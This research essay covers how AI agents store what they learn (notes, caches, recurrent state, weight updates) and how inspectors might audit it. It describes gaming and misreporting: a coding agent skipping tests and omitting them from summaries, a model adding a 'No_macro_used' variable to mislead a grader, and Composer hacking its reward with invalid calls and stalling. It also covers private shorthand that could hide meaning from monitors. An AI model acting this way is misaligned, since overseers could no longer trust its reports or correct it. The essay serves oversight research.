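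The loss can be hard to notice because the agent keeps doing its job well. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran coding agents on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The instructions contain three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, though this rests on two programs and a model's judgement of which rules were missing. Yet compacting earlier, and therefore more often, made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to compare.

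Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading the files it has written, but the rules exist only in its context. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An instruction such as "Ask before skipping a test" is therefore especially likely to be lost.

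Several remedies seem to work. Extracting the user's constraints in a separate step and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full context to a file before each compaction. This didn't improve the agents' scores, and one model did worse, but an inspector could compare the file with the summary to see what was missing.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also suggests that rewriting a context causes constraints to disappear, while merely shortening it does not. Part of its evidence is a study in which replacing old tool output with placeholders worked as well as summarising it. Salle and colleagues point out that both methods left the original instructions in place. The study therefore can't show which method is better at preserving constraints.

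A summary can also lose the limits on who may rely on a statement and for what. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, the system kept a claim but dropped the source's restrictions on using it. For example, a programmer's remark that she sometimes skips a slow test on her own machine could become "skipping slow tests is allowed". Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

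Keeping every original record avoids these losses, but old entries can then contradict new ones. When facts changed over time, these contradictions made agents whose memory only added entries do worse than agents with no memory. Withdrawing the contradicted entries fixed this. A company could remove those entries from the agent's active memory and still keep them in an archive for inspectors.

### Harmless notes that combine badly

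The skipped-test lesson may not be in any one note. Suppose the agent's memory contains these four, among many others:

- A: "If a failure has nothing to do with your change, skip the test so that the suite can finish."
- B: "If a test still fails after three repair attempts, treat the failure as unrelated to your change."
- C: "Keep summaries for reviewers short, and list only the tests that ran."
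- D: "The payment tests guard against charging customers twice. Never skip them."

Each arose for an innocent reason. A programmer suggested A after an unreliable test blocked everyone's work. The agent wrote B after wasting hours on a broken test, and C after a reviewer complained about long summaries.

The agent now has to fix a payment test that times out. It fails three times, so under B the failure counts as unrelated to its change. Under A it may then skip the test, and under C it leaves the skipped test out of its summary. The reviewer sees a short list of passing tests and approves the work. Together, A, B and C lead the agent to skip the test without reporting it, although none of them mentions careless reviewers or recommends hiding anything.

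Note D would have prevented this, but only if the agent had read it. Many harnesses compare a note's embedding, m, with that of the current request, q, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank, two of the frameworks that Zhao and colleagues tested, both rank stored items by this value and put the top three into the context. If A, B and C score 0.83, 0.81 and 0.76, and D scores 0.75, D is left out and the agent never sees the warning.

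An inspector who looks at the scores would learn which notes scored highest, but not why. An embedding typically contains hundreds or thousands of numbers with no individual meaning, so nobody can tell from them whether D scored lower because of its topic, its length or its phrasing. Often the inspector won't even have the scores. Hu and colleagues report that users and developers still lack tools for tracing which memories an agent retrieved and how these influenced its output.

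Selection can also mislead someone who tests the notes by deleting them. If the inspector deletes C, the note about short summaries, D moves up into third place and the agent stops skipping payment tests. C then appears to have caused the skipping, but the agent stopped because it could now see D. Duplicates cause the opposite error. If the memory contains two copies of A, deleting one changes nothing, so A appears to have no effect. The inspector can avoid both errors by holding the rest of the retrieved set fixed and replacing every copy of the note under test.

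Checking every combination of notes is impractical, because a memory of 200 notes contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. But if the harness records which notes it retrieved for each task, the inspector needs to examine only the groups the agent saw. The record should also include the notes that ranked just too low to be retrieved, since the missing warning mattered as much here as the notes that were present.

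### Wording that outsiders don't share

An agent writes notes for its own later use, and it can earn a reward for completing tasks even if nobody else can understand them. Some developers now train models to write such notes. Salle and colleagues mention Cursor, which uses reinforcement learning to train its coding model in a loop that includes summarising the model's own context, and MemAgent, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to maintain a fixed-length memory. Limiting the length of notes while rewarding later success could plausibly push models towards private shorthand.

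Such shorthand might look like ordinary English. Common words usually take only one token each, so unusual abbreviations save few tokens and can even use more. Giving an ordinary phrase a special meaning would often be more efficient. For example, "Handle payments the usual way" could come to mean skipping the tests, and a reviewer would have no reason to question it.

Few studies seem to have measured this directly in working agents. In signalling games that require a shared code, two language models can develop one through repeated play, and a private notebook helps them keep it stable, but ordinary work doesn't reward a code in the same way. In Biddulph and Carroll's prompt optimization experiments, some ordinary-looking phrases had effects that a reader wouldn't expect, even though the optimizer was an untrained language model writing normal English.

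Poor notes may be garbage, which is useless to the agent too, rather than shorthand, which would still help the agent that wrote it. In the ScienceWorld comparison, the judge classed entries as garbage about twenty times as often in the accumulated memory as in the fresh memories. Text that reads normally could also carry hidden content that only another model would pick up.

### Testing the notes

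Text has a practical advantage here, because anyone who can edit a file and rerun the agent can test what a note does without access to the model's weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did this with a memory for WebShop, a simulated online shop. Removing one stored procedure raised the success rate, because the procedure had kept the agent clicking through pages of results instead of buying the product.

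The number of runs needed to test a note depends on the size of its effect. If an agent skips failing tests 90% of the time with the note and 10% without it, about ten runs under each condition are enough to see the difference. To distinguish 30% from 20% reliably, the company would need roughly 300 runs under each condition. It can do this for a few suspicious notes, but probably not for every note in a large memory.

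An inspector can test a note for private shorthand by having a different model restate it in plain language, then giving the agent the restated version. If the agent then behaves differently, the original wording contained something the restatement missed. The test doesn't show what was missed, but it does show that people shouldn't take the note at face value.

The company can also give the same notes to a second model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested one ALFWorld memory on three Qwen models of different sizes. GPT-5.4 had started the memory, and a smaller model then kept updating it. All three models performed worse as the updates continued, so the problem was probably in the notes rather than in one particular model. If a second model also starts skipping tests when it reads the coding agent's notes, the notes are enough to cause the behaviour. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret,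 because the first model may already have tended to skip tests, or it may get information from the notes that the second model doesn't.

A more direct test of legibility would be to show the notes to a person or a second model, ask them to predict what the agent will do in a particular situation, and then run the agent. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the next post in the sequence by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, proposes a benchmark for how interpretable different learning methods are. It also raises the objection that such a benchmark could draw attention to subtle differences between methods when the large step from text to weights matters more. But text memories can differ a great deal from one another. An inspector could find the missing warning about payment tests in a memory that keeps its original records and logs each retrieval, but a memory that keeps only rewritten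 summaries might no longer contain it.

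## Latent state: what it holds and how far it can be read

If a coding agent keeps its lesson about skipped tests as latent state, the lesson is stored as thousands or billions of numbers. An inspector can read a notes file directly, though some of its sentences may mislead, but needs special tools to turn these numbers into words. The tools have improved a lot since 2025, but they miss things, and some invent details. The inspector has a much better chance of working out what the numbers hold if the text that produced them still exists.

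### Forms of latent state

A transformer writes latent state whenever it runs, because every token it reads adds vectors to the KV cache. Developers can also train these vectors, keep rewriting a fixed set of them, or feed them back into the model.

| Form | What writes it | How long it normally lasts | Where the source text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Ordinary forward passes | One session, unless someone saves it | In the session's own tokens |
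| Trained cache | Training on a chosen set of documents | Until someone deletes it | In those documents |
| Recurrent state | A small update after every token | As long as the agent runs | Spread over the agent's whole history |
| Memory pool, as in MemoryLLM | The model, as it takes in new text | Across sessions | Spread over everything the model took in |
| Fed-back hidden state | Each forward pass, for the next one | One answer | In the prompt and the answer so far |
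| Vectors sent to another agent | The sending agent's forward passes | Until the receiver has used them | In the sender's context |

Researchers informally call the last two forms neuralese. Nobody can read a vector message as it passes between agents, though a developer could log it along with the text in the sender's context.

### How much it could hold

The size of a KV cache is easy to calculate. For each token,

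bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. A KV head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is the number of entries in each vector. A medium-sized model with 32 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number stores 131,072 bytes, or about a million bits, for every token. If its vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, each token conveys at most log₂ 262,144 = 18 bits, so the cache takes up about 58,000 times as many bits as the token. For a history of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up 13 gigabytes and the text about 225 kilobytes.

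Latent state is far larger than text by these figures, but most of the extra size isn't extra information. A frozen model computes its cache from the tokens, so anyone with the weights and the tokens can recompute it, apart from rounding errors. A hundred tokens carry at most 1,800 bits, so their cache can't carry more than that about the past, however much space it occupies.

The cache adds inferences the model has already made from the text. A model that has read a month of job logs may already have inferred from several approvals that reviewers ignore skipped tests, even if no sentence in the logs states it. A person with the logs has the same evidence but would still have to draw the conclusion.

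Much of the space a full cache takes up is also unnecessary. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) matched the answer quality of a full cache with 38.6 times less memory on average.

### Caches made by training

A Cartridge is a small KV cache that a developer trains to replace a long document. On a single H100 GPU, the peak speed of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Existing methods of compressing a cache lost quality quickly once they shrank it by more than half.

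The obvious way to train a small cache is to have the model predict the document's text with it. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this produced caches from which the model could recite the document perfectly, using 107 times less memory than usual, but it then did badly on other kinds of question. Their remedy, called self-study, has two steps. First the model quizzes itself about the document, one chunk at a time if the document is too long, and so produces a large set of synthetic conversations. Some of the starting prompts steer it towards the document's overall structure. Training then adjusts the key and value vectors until the model behaves as if it had the document in front of it:

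F_Z(· | q) ≈ F(· | C ⊕ q)

The left side is the model's distribution of answers when it has the Cartridge Z and the question q. The right side is its distribution when its context contains the document C followed by q. The model's weights stay frozen in both cases.

The resulting caches allowed 26.4 times higher peak throughput when a server handled many users with different documents. A Llama model also translated Kalamang, a language with few speakers, better with a Cartridge it had built from a 484,000-token textbook on the language than with the book's first 130,000 tokens in its context. A model can load two Cartridges side by side without further training and answer questions that involve both documents.

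A Cartridge is close to a weight update because gradient descent produces it, but it counts as latent state because it persists as a set of vectors that the model attends to. At the average compression, a Cartridge for a 100,000-token document takes up as much memory as a prompt of about 2,600 tokens. Its positions need not correspond to any words in the document, so the inspector can't read them one by one.

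The inspector can still check the Cartridge against the document. Suppose the software company trains a Cartridge on a month of its agent's job logs. The inspector gives the agent a failing test twice, once with the Cartridge and once with the relevant logs in its context. If the agent skips the test both times, it is learning to do so from the logs themselves, and the inspector can search them for the approvals responsible. If it skips the test only with the Cartridge, something probably went wrong in the self-study, and the inspector can look for the cause in the synthetic conversations. The company can remove the lesson simply but crudely, by no longer loading the Cartridge or by training a new one without the offending logs.

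### State that a model keeps rewriting

An agent that runs for months will outgrow any context window. *LiveMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a second memory to an existing transformer. The transformer's attention covers the system prompt and a limited window of recent text. As new text arrives, the software drops the oldest part of the KV cache. A side branch in every layer maintains a fixed-size matrix, which it updates with each token and never clears, so the matrix retains some information from the dropped text.

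The branch uses a design called Gated DeltaNet-2. For each token the model computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as it does for attention. It then changes the matrix S as follows:

S̄ = Diag(exp(g)) · S_old

ρ = w ⊙ v − S̄ᵀ(b ⊙ k)

S_new = S̄ + k ρᵀ

r = S_newᵀ q

The first line fades the old contents at rates g, which the model sets. The second subtracts what the matrix already holds under that key from the new value. The gates w and b, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, control how much to write and how much to erase. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The third line writes the result into the matrix, and the last reads from it. The model adds the reading r to the output of ordinary attention.

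A small example shows why such a matrix is hard to audit. Suppose both gates are fully open and nothing fades. The model first stores v₁ ("the reviewer approved a skipped test") under key k₁, then v₂ ("the reviewer rejected a skipped payment test") under k₂. The keys overlap because the situations are similar. If both keys have length 1 and k₁ · k₂ is 0.6, reading with k₂ returns exactly v₂, but reading with k₁ now returns 0.64 v₁ + 0.6 v₂, a blend of both lessons.

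The matrix keeps no record that the older lesson changed, whereas a notes file would show the same change as an edited line. After a hundred thousand tokens, the matrix has had as many such updates, and an inspector can only check what it returns for a particular query.

To get the model to use this memory, Liu, Sun and colleagues had to train it on tasks in which most of the history had already left the window. They warn that a model may otherwise learn to bypass the memory and rely on text still in the window. So a memory state may exist without affecting behaviour, like the stored lessons that agents ignored. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B, out of 1, with a limited context.

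| Kind of task | Model alone | With retrieval of stored text | With LiveMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering conversations | 0.219 | 0.348 | 0.264 |
| Learning categories and preferences from examples | 0.622 | 0.513 | 0.678 |
| Questions about long documents | 0.282 | 0.358 | 0.376 |

Retrieving text was clearly better than LiveMem for recalling what someone had said, but LiveMem did better when the model had to pick up a pattern from many examples. A recurrent state might therefore store a pattern such as "Reviewers here don't check skipped tests" rather well, while losing the individual approvals that would let anyone trace it.

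### Hidden states fed back into the model

An ordinary language model discards its most processed result after every token. This result is the last layer's hidden state, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, which the software uses to pick one token. The software feeds only that token back into the first layer. The KV cache preserves intermediate results, but a result from one layer is available only to the layers above it, so it can't go through the whole model again.

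Coconut, an early alternative, fed hidden states back into the first layer so that part of the reasoning took place without words. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the words and feed the hidden state back alongside them. The next input is

(W^H h) ⊙ σ(W^G e)

Here h is the previous hidden state and e is the embedding of the token just chosen. Training sets the two matrices W, and σ maps every number to between 0 and 1. The token filters the content supplied by the hidden state. This adds under 1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

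Training is harder because each input depends on the previous output, so the model can no longer process all positions at once. Wang and colleagues approximate the loop with two or three parallel passes over the text, each using the hidden states from the pass before. They use the ordinary procedure for the first 75% of training. When they then used only two passes, the loop became unstable if it ran longer than in training. Using three passes in 3% of the batches fixed this.

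A one-billion-parameter model trained this way on 400 billion tokens, and then tuned to follow instructions, solved 71.0% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems with feedback on and 67.9% with it off. A standard model trained on the same number of tokens solved 68.4%. Before instruction tuning, feedback also tended to shorten the model's written reasoning, presumably because the hidden state carried some of the intermediate results. The effect was weaker after tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to spell everything out from the example answers used for tuning.

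So the transcript of such a model may omit steps that took place in the vectors. But someone who has the transcript and the weights can recover the vectors, because the tokens still determine them. In a test on four mathematics answers averaging 420 tokens, three parallel passes over the stored tokens rebuilt the KV cache to within about 1.2%, and the rebuilt cache gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Four answers is a small sample, but if the result holds up, a company could keep only the text and still apply reading tools to the hidden states months later.

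Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the last layer is the best one to feed back, in *Attention Latent Feedback*. In two models, feeding back a layer somewhat below the top gave slightly lower prediction error, though each comparison rests on a single run. Their design lets every part of the model read the previous token's results from the same depth and above. In a four-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 45.1% to 47.0%, and intermediate layers accounted for most of the benefit.

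Results from intermediate layers could be harder to read than the last layer's hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to predict a word, so translating it into words is relatively easy. Intermediate results have no such direct connection to the vocabulary.

### Probes and the logit lens

The simplest reading tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property in a vector. To build one for skipped tests, the inspector would collect activations from many runs, label each run by whether the agent went on to skip a test, and fit a vector w and a number b so that

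p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for activations h from runs with skipping and close to 0 for the others. The probe then gives a probability for any new activation. It is cheap enough to run on every token and can't make up a story, but it answers only the question that someone thought to ask. It may also pick up something that merely accompanies skipping, such as a long error message.

Probes can extract information from fed-back states. Wang and colleagues trained probes on activations from the end of a synthetic sequence to recover facts determined by its start. Feedback made probes on the model's lower layers significantly more accurate, because those layers now received information that had been confined to the upper layers.

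The logit lens needs no labels. Every language model has a matrix that converts its final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If the top tokens at a failing test are "skip", "ignore" and "pass", the inspector has a reason to investigate further. A list of tokens can't express a relation such as "skip the test because the reviewer won't look".

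### Asking a model about the numbers

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build theirs as follows. They run the model under inspection, the target, on some text and copy its activations from one layer. They then write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and put a row of placeholder tokens in front of it. After the oracle's second layer, they add one copied vector v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

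h' = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. The oracle, which starts as a copy of the target, then answers in ordinary language.

It learns to do this from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the target received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some require it to predict the words just before or after those whose activations it is given. Training takes ten hours on one H100 for an eight-billion-parameter model.

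Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. For models that hinted at a secret word but never stated it, the oracles named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations, which was based on the logit lens. For a model that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. Despite these improvements, an oracle that misses the secret word four times in five can't show that a model has no secret. On one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle also did worse than writing the start of a confession, such as "The secret is", and letting the model continue, which requires no activations.

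Correct answers can be misleading too. *Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* points out that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and then answer from that text. It might recover "reviewer approved, one test skipped" and infer from those words that the agent had learned to skip tests, though the target model may not have drawn that conclusion. Recovering the text would still be useful to an inspector who has lost the original logs, but it isn't evidence of what the model concluded from it.

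When researchers at Anthropic trained their own oracles, small changes in the wording of a question also moved scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently described a plan to make a brand name memorable. The researchers had used a minimal training recipe, which probably made this worse.

### Translating activations into text and back

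The same researchers, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool that needs no questions. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a few short paragraphs, z, about it. The reconstructor sees only these paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction error small:

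L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that if the vector can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain much of the vector's information.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Training both models on text summaries written by Claude brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At least a fifth of the variance is missing from the description, and nobody knows whether that part is noise or something an inspector would want to see.

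The training objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

One of their cases resembles the coding agent and its skipped tests. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to true. Its written output didn't explain why, so a monitor that saw only the text would have had to guess the motive. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

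The tool also picked up models' suspicions that they were being tested. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned a test in writing. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rates fell, as expected, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But in one evaluation the model wrote about being tested more often than the tool detected the suspicion, probably because the tool sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long.

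The best-known fault of these autoencoders is that they invent details. Given a text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such false claims were common, and further training didn't make them less so. They were usually related to the text's subject, and claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish these patterns only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the patterns also hold for claims about what a model is planning, which matter most to an inspector.

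The reconstructor can be used to test some claims about causes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet about a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with a rhyme that fit the edited description. An inspector could try the same with "reviewers don't check skipped tests", but a failed edit wouldn't prove much, since the relevant information may be in another layer or spread over many tokens.

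The choice of layer can determine whether the tool finds anything. In an audit of a model with a hidden motive, descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way up didn't. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that can't describe its planted trigger, even though other tools can detect the trigger.

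### A model whose vectors stayed mostly readable

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 steps, although it usually needs only 12 to 16. Each step passes the current tokens and one vector per position to the next. These vectors don't outlast the answer, so they aren't a memory of earlier jobs. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examines them closely, and its results are relevant to any system that passes vectors to itself.

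How opaque DiffusionGemma is depends largely on whether people can read these vectors. If they can't, its longest computation without a readable step is up to 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4, the standard model it is based on. If they can, the factor falls to 1.1.

The vector at each position is the average of all the token embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model computes for each token. If the model assigns a probability of 70% to "repair" and 30% to "skip", the vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "repair" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "skip". This makes it natural to replace each vector with a short list of likely tokens.

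Engels and colleagues kept the information about tokens with a probability above 3% and flattened the rest. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks didn't drop. Keeping the eight most likely tokens also worked. This is better evidence than a plausible translation, because it shows the model can do these tasks with only the part people can read.

They then looked at the tokens from 800 real user prompts. With the 3% threshold, even in the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens were guesses at the final text, meaning that they matched or closely resembled the word that ended up at that position or within ten positions of it. The lists of eight contained many unrelated tokens, especially in late steps. Most of these are probably noise, since by then the model gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven hardly matter, but Engels and colleagues say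 they can't rule out hidden reasoning there.

Monitors that read only the finished text did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought. But DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one available test for misbehaviour, so the comparison does not show how well monitors would catch it misbehaving, which is the most important case.

Some of the model's reasoning disappears from the finished text. In one task it had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often wrote the digit 3 first, used it to work out the following numbers, and replaced it with "Gold" only at the end. In another case it answered a question about square numbers with 9, finished the explanation that followed, and then changed the 9 to 8. A record of the intermediate steps shows both changes, but a monitor would have to read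 up to 48 versions of every passage.

Engels and colleagues warn against expecting the same from other designs. DiffusionGemma writes long answers over several canvases and passes only text between them, which may have made it easier to monitor. Heavy training on outcomes alone might also lead a model to use its vectors in less readable ways. The biggest difference is probably that DiffusionGemma turns its hidden state into token probabilities before passing it on, while the full-bandwidth transformer passes on the hidden state itself.

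Attempts to read other latent reasoning have had mixed results. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that successfully applied the logit lens to CODI, a model trained to compress its written reasoning into vectors. However, they struggled to get the lens to work on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers, which are the layers Xiong and colleagues found most useful to feed back.

### Reading a state that has lost its source

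Most of this evidence comes from activations that a model produced while processing a text the researchers had, so they could check the tools' output against that text. A recurrent matrix or a memory pool that has been in use for months is harder to read and to check. An oracle or an autoencoder can't take it as input directly because it isn't an activation, and the text that produced it may be gone.

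The inspector can still load the state, give the agent a failing test and examine the activations. In LiveMem, the memory's contribution in each layer is a separate term added to the model's ordinary attention, so the inspector can switch the memory off by setting that term to zero. If the agent skips the test with the memory on and repairs it with the memory off, the memory is causing the skipping, whatever the reading tools show. The inspector can also give an activation oracle the difference between the activations with and without the memory, and asking about it might reveal what the memory contributed. It is uncertain whether the oracle would answer correctly, because its training includes no such differences.

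Inspecting an agent on a chosen task finds only what that task brings out. An agent that skips tests only in one repository, or only late on a Friday, would pass if the inspector didn't try that condition. If the agent stored what it learned in a notes file, one search would cover every situation.

Keeping the logs solves much of the problem, because a recurrent state depends only on the weights and on what the agent has read. The company can replay the logs up to any date, rebuild the state and find the session after which the agent began to skip tests. It can then replay everything except that session to get a state without the lesson. The model has to process the whole history again, and the rebuilt state may also differ in other ways, because the agent would process later sessions from a different state. Without the logs, the company can only restore an earlier saved copy of the state,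 losing everything the agent has learned since.

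## What a weight update stores

A weight update stores what a system has learned as small changes to many numbers, often millions or billions, and nobody can read what was learned directly from those changes. An inspector's best clue is usually the training data. In many experiments, the data is a fair guide to what the model learned, but in others, models learned much more than a reader of the data would have expected, sometimes including traits that never appeared in the data.

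### From an experience to a changed parameter

Suppose the software company regularly trains its coding agent on the agent's own job logs. It first chooses which logs to use and, for some methods, gives each one a reward, such as 1 if the reviewer approved the work and 0 if not. The training software then computes a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to what the training asks for. If the model simply learns to imitate the logs, the loss for each token is

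ℓ = −log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.61, and one with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Next, the software computes the gradient, ∇ℓ, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. It then moves every trainable parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

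θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this for one batch of examples after another.

Reinforcement learning changes the loss. In a simple version, the loss for an attempt is −A · log p(attempt), where A is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at a job with a failing test. It skips the test in two attempts, which the reviewer approves, and leaves it failing in the other two, which the reviewer rejects. If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, the average is 0.5, so A is +0.5 for the approved attempts and −0.5 for the rejected ones. The update raises the probability of everything the agent did in the approved attempts, including the order in which it opened files and the tone of its summary. The calculation doesn't identify the skipped test as the reason for the approval. An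 agent with text memory would at least write down a guess about the reason, which someone could check.

### The numbers in an adapter

A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. An adapter attached to 200 such matrices has about 13 million numbers to train. (Many implementations also multiply BA by a constant that the developer chooses.)

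For an input vector x, the adapter adds BAx to the layer's output. A reduces x to eight numbers, and B turns them into a change in the output. With a rank of 1 instead of 8, this would be almost simple enough to interpret. A would measure how strongly the input resembles one pattern, perhaps a failing test, and B would add one fixed vector scaled by that measurement, perhaps one that makes "skip" more likely.

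Even then, the lesson would be spread across many numbers. When a model trains on one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, one representing the layer's input and the other the effect of its output on the loss. Almost every entry in the gradient is nonzero, so one token from one log changes almost every trainable weight, and the next token changes them again. If a weight ends up 0.03 higher, one session may have added 0.05 and another subtracted 0.02, or other changes may have produced the same total. Each step also starts from the weights left by previous steps, so the same session would have produced a different change a week later.

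The individual numbers in an adapter are arbitrary as well. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA the same, and so leaves the model's behaviour the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix R with eight rows and columns,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

An inspector therefore has to look for meaning in the product, or in the directions along which it changes the layer's output.

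The loss doesn't show what an adapter has stored either. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to reproduce texts word for word and found cases in which the average loss was near zero but the model got almost none of the tokens right. Suppose the model gives 199 tokens of a 200-token answer a probability of 99% each, and the remaining one 10%. The average loss is only 0.02, but a model that always picks its most likely token will probably get that one wrong and then predict the rest of the answer from the wrong text. If the right token has a probability above 50%, the model is certain to pick it. On a phone book of names and numbers, a Llama model with a rank-64 adapter recalled 59.3% of entries exactly after ordinary training, and 100% after training that concentrated on tokens still below that threshold. Tokens below the threshold may also help explain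 why the models that Song and colleagues trained for one step never stated the facts they had been learning.

### Production data as a reward

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, already updates its commercial coding model, Composer, this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science), describes how Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions and turns users' responses into rewards. The company then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version, and releases it if performance hasn't dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours.

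Because the cycle is short, each version trains mostly on data it produced itself. Training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Cursor reports that, in a comparison with live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first threw away examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The editing rate fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

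Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in production, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. This seems right for failures that users notice. But a skipped test could easily stay in the codebase without anyone complaining, and it would then count as a success. Cursor caught the second hack because it monitored the editing rate.

Tracing such a habit would be difficult because an update every five hours means up to 33 a week, each based on far more text than anyone could read. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. That could narrow the search to one company's data, but the habits of its reviewers would then have more influence on the model.

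### Distilling a context into weights

A developer with a useful text, such as a long file of notes, can train a model to behave as if it had read the text. The original model answers many questions with the notes in its context, and the new version trains on those answers without seeing the notes. A Cartridge has the same aim, but its training changes a set of stored vectors instead of the weights.

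This is one of the easier kinds of weight update to check, provided the company keeps the notes. An inspector can then test the new model against them, as with a Cartridge and its source text. But the answers used for training also reflect whatever else the original model does when it reads the notes, including any conclusions it draws and any habits it shows.

### Changing fewer weights

When training changes weights that also serve other purposes, the model can lose abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) measured this by teaching a model with 1.3 billion parameters a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts, then testing it on NaturalQuestions, an unrelated set of questions. The model's NaturalQuestions score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by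 11% with sparse memory finetuning, the paper's own method, for the same amount of new learning.

Their model has a memory layer in the middle of the network. The layer contains a million slots, and each token looks up only a few of them. In each training step, the software changes only the 500 slots that are most specific to the new material, using this score for slot i:

score(i) = (share of this batch's lookups that go to slot i) × log((|B| + 1) / (n_i + 1))

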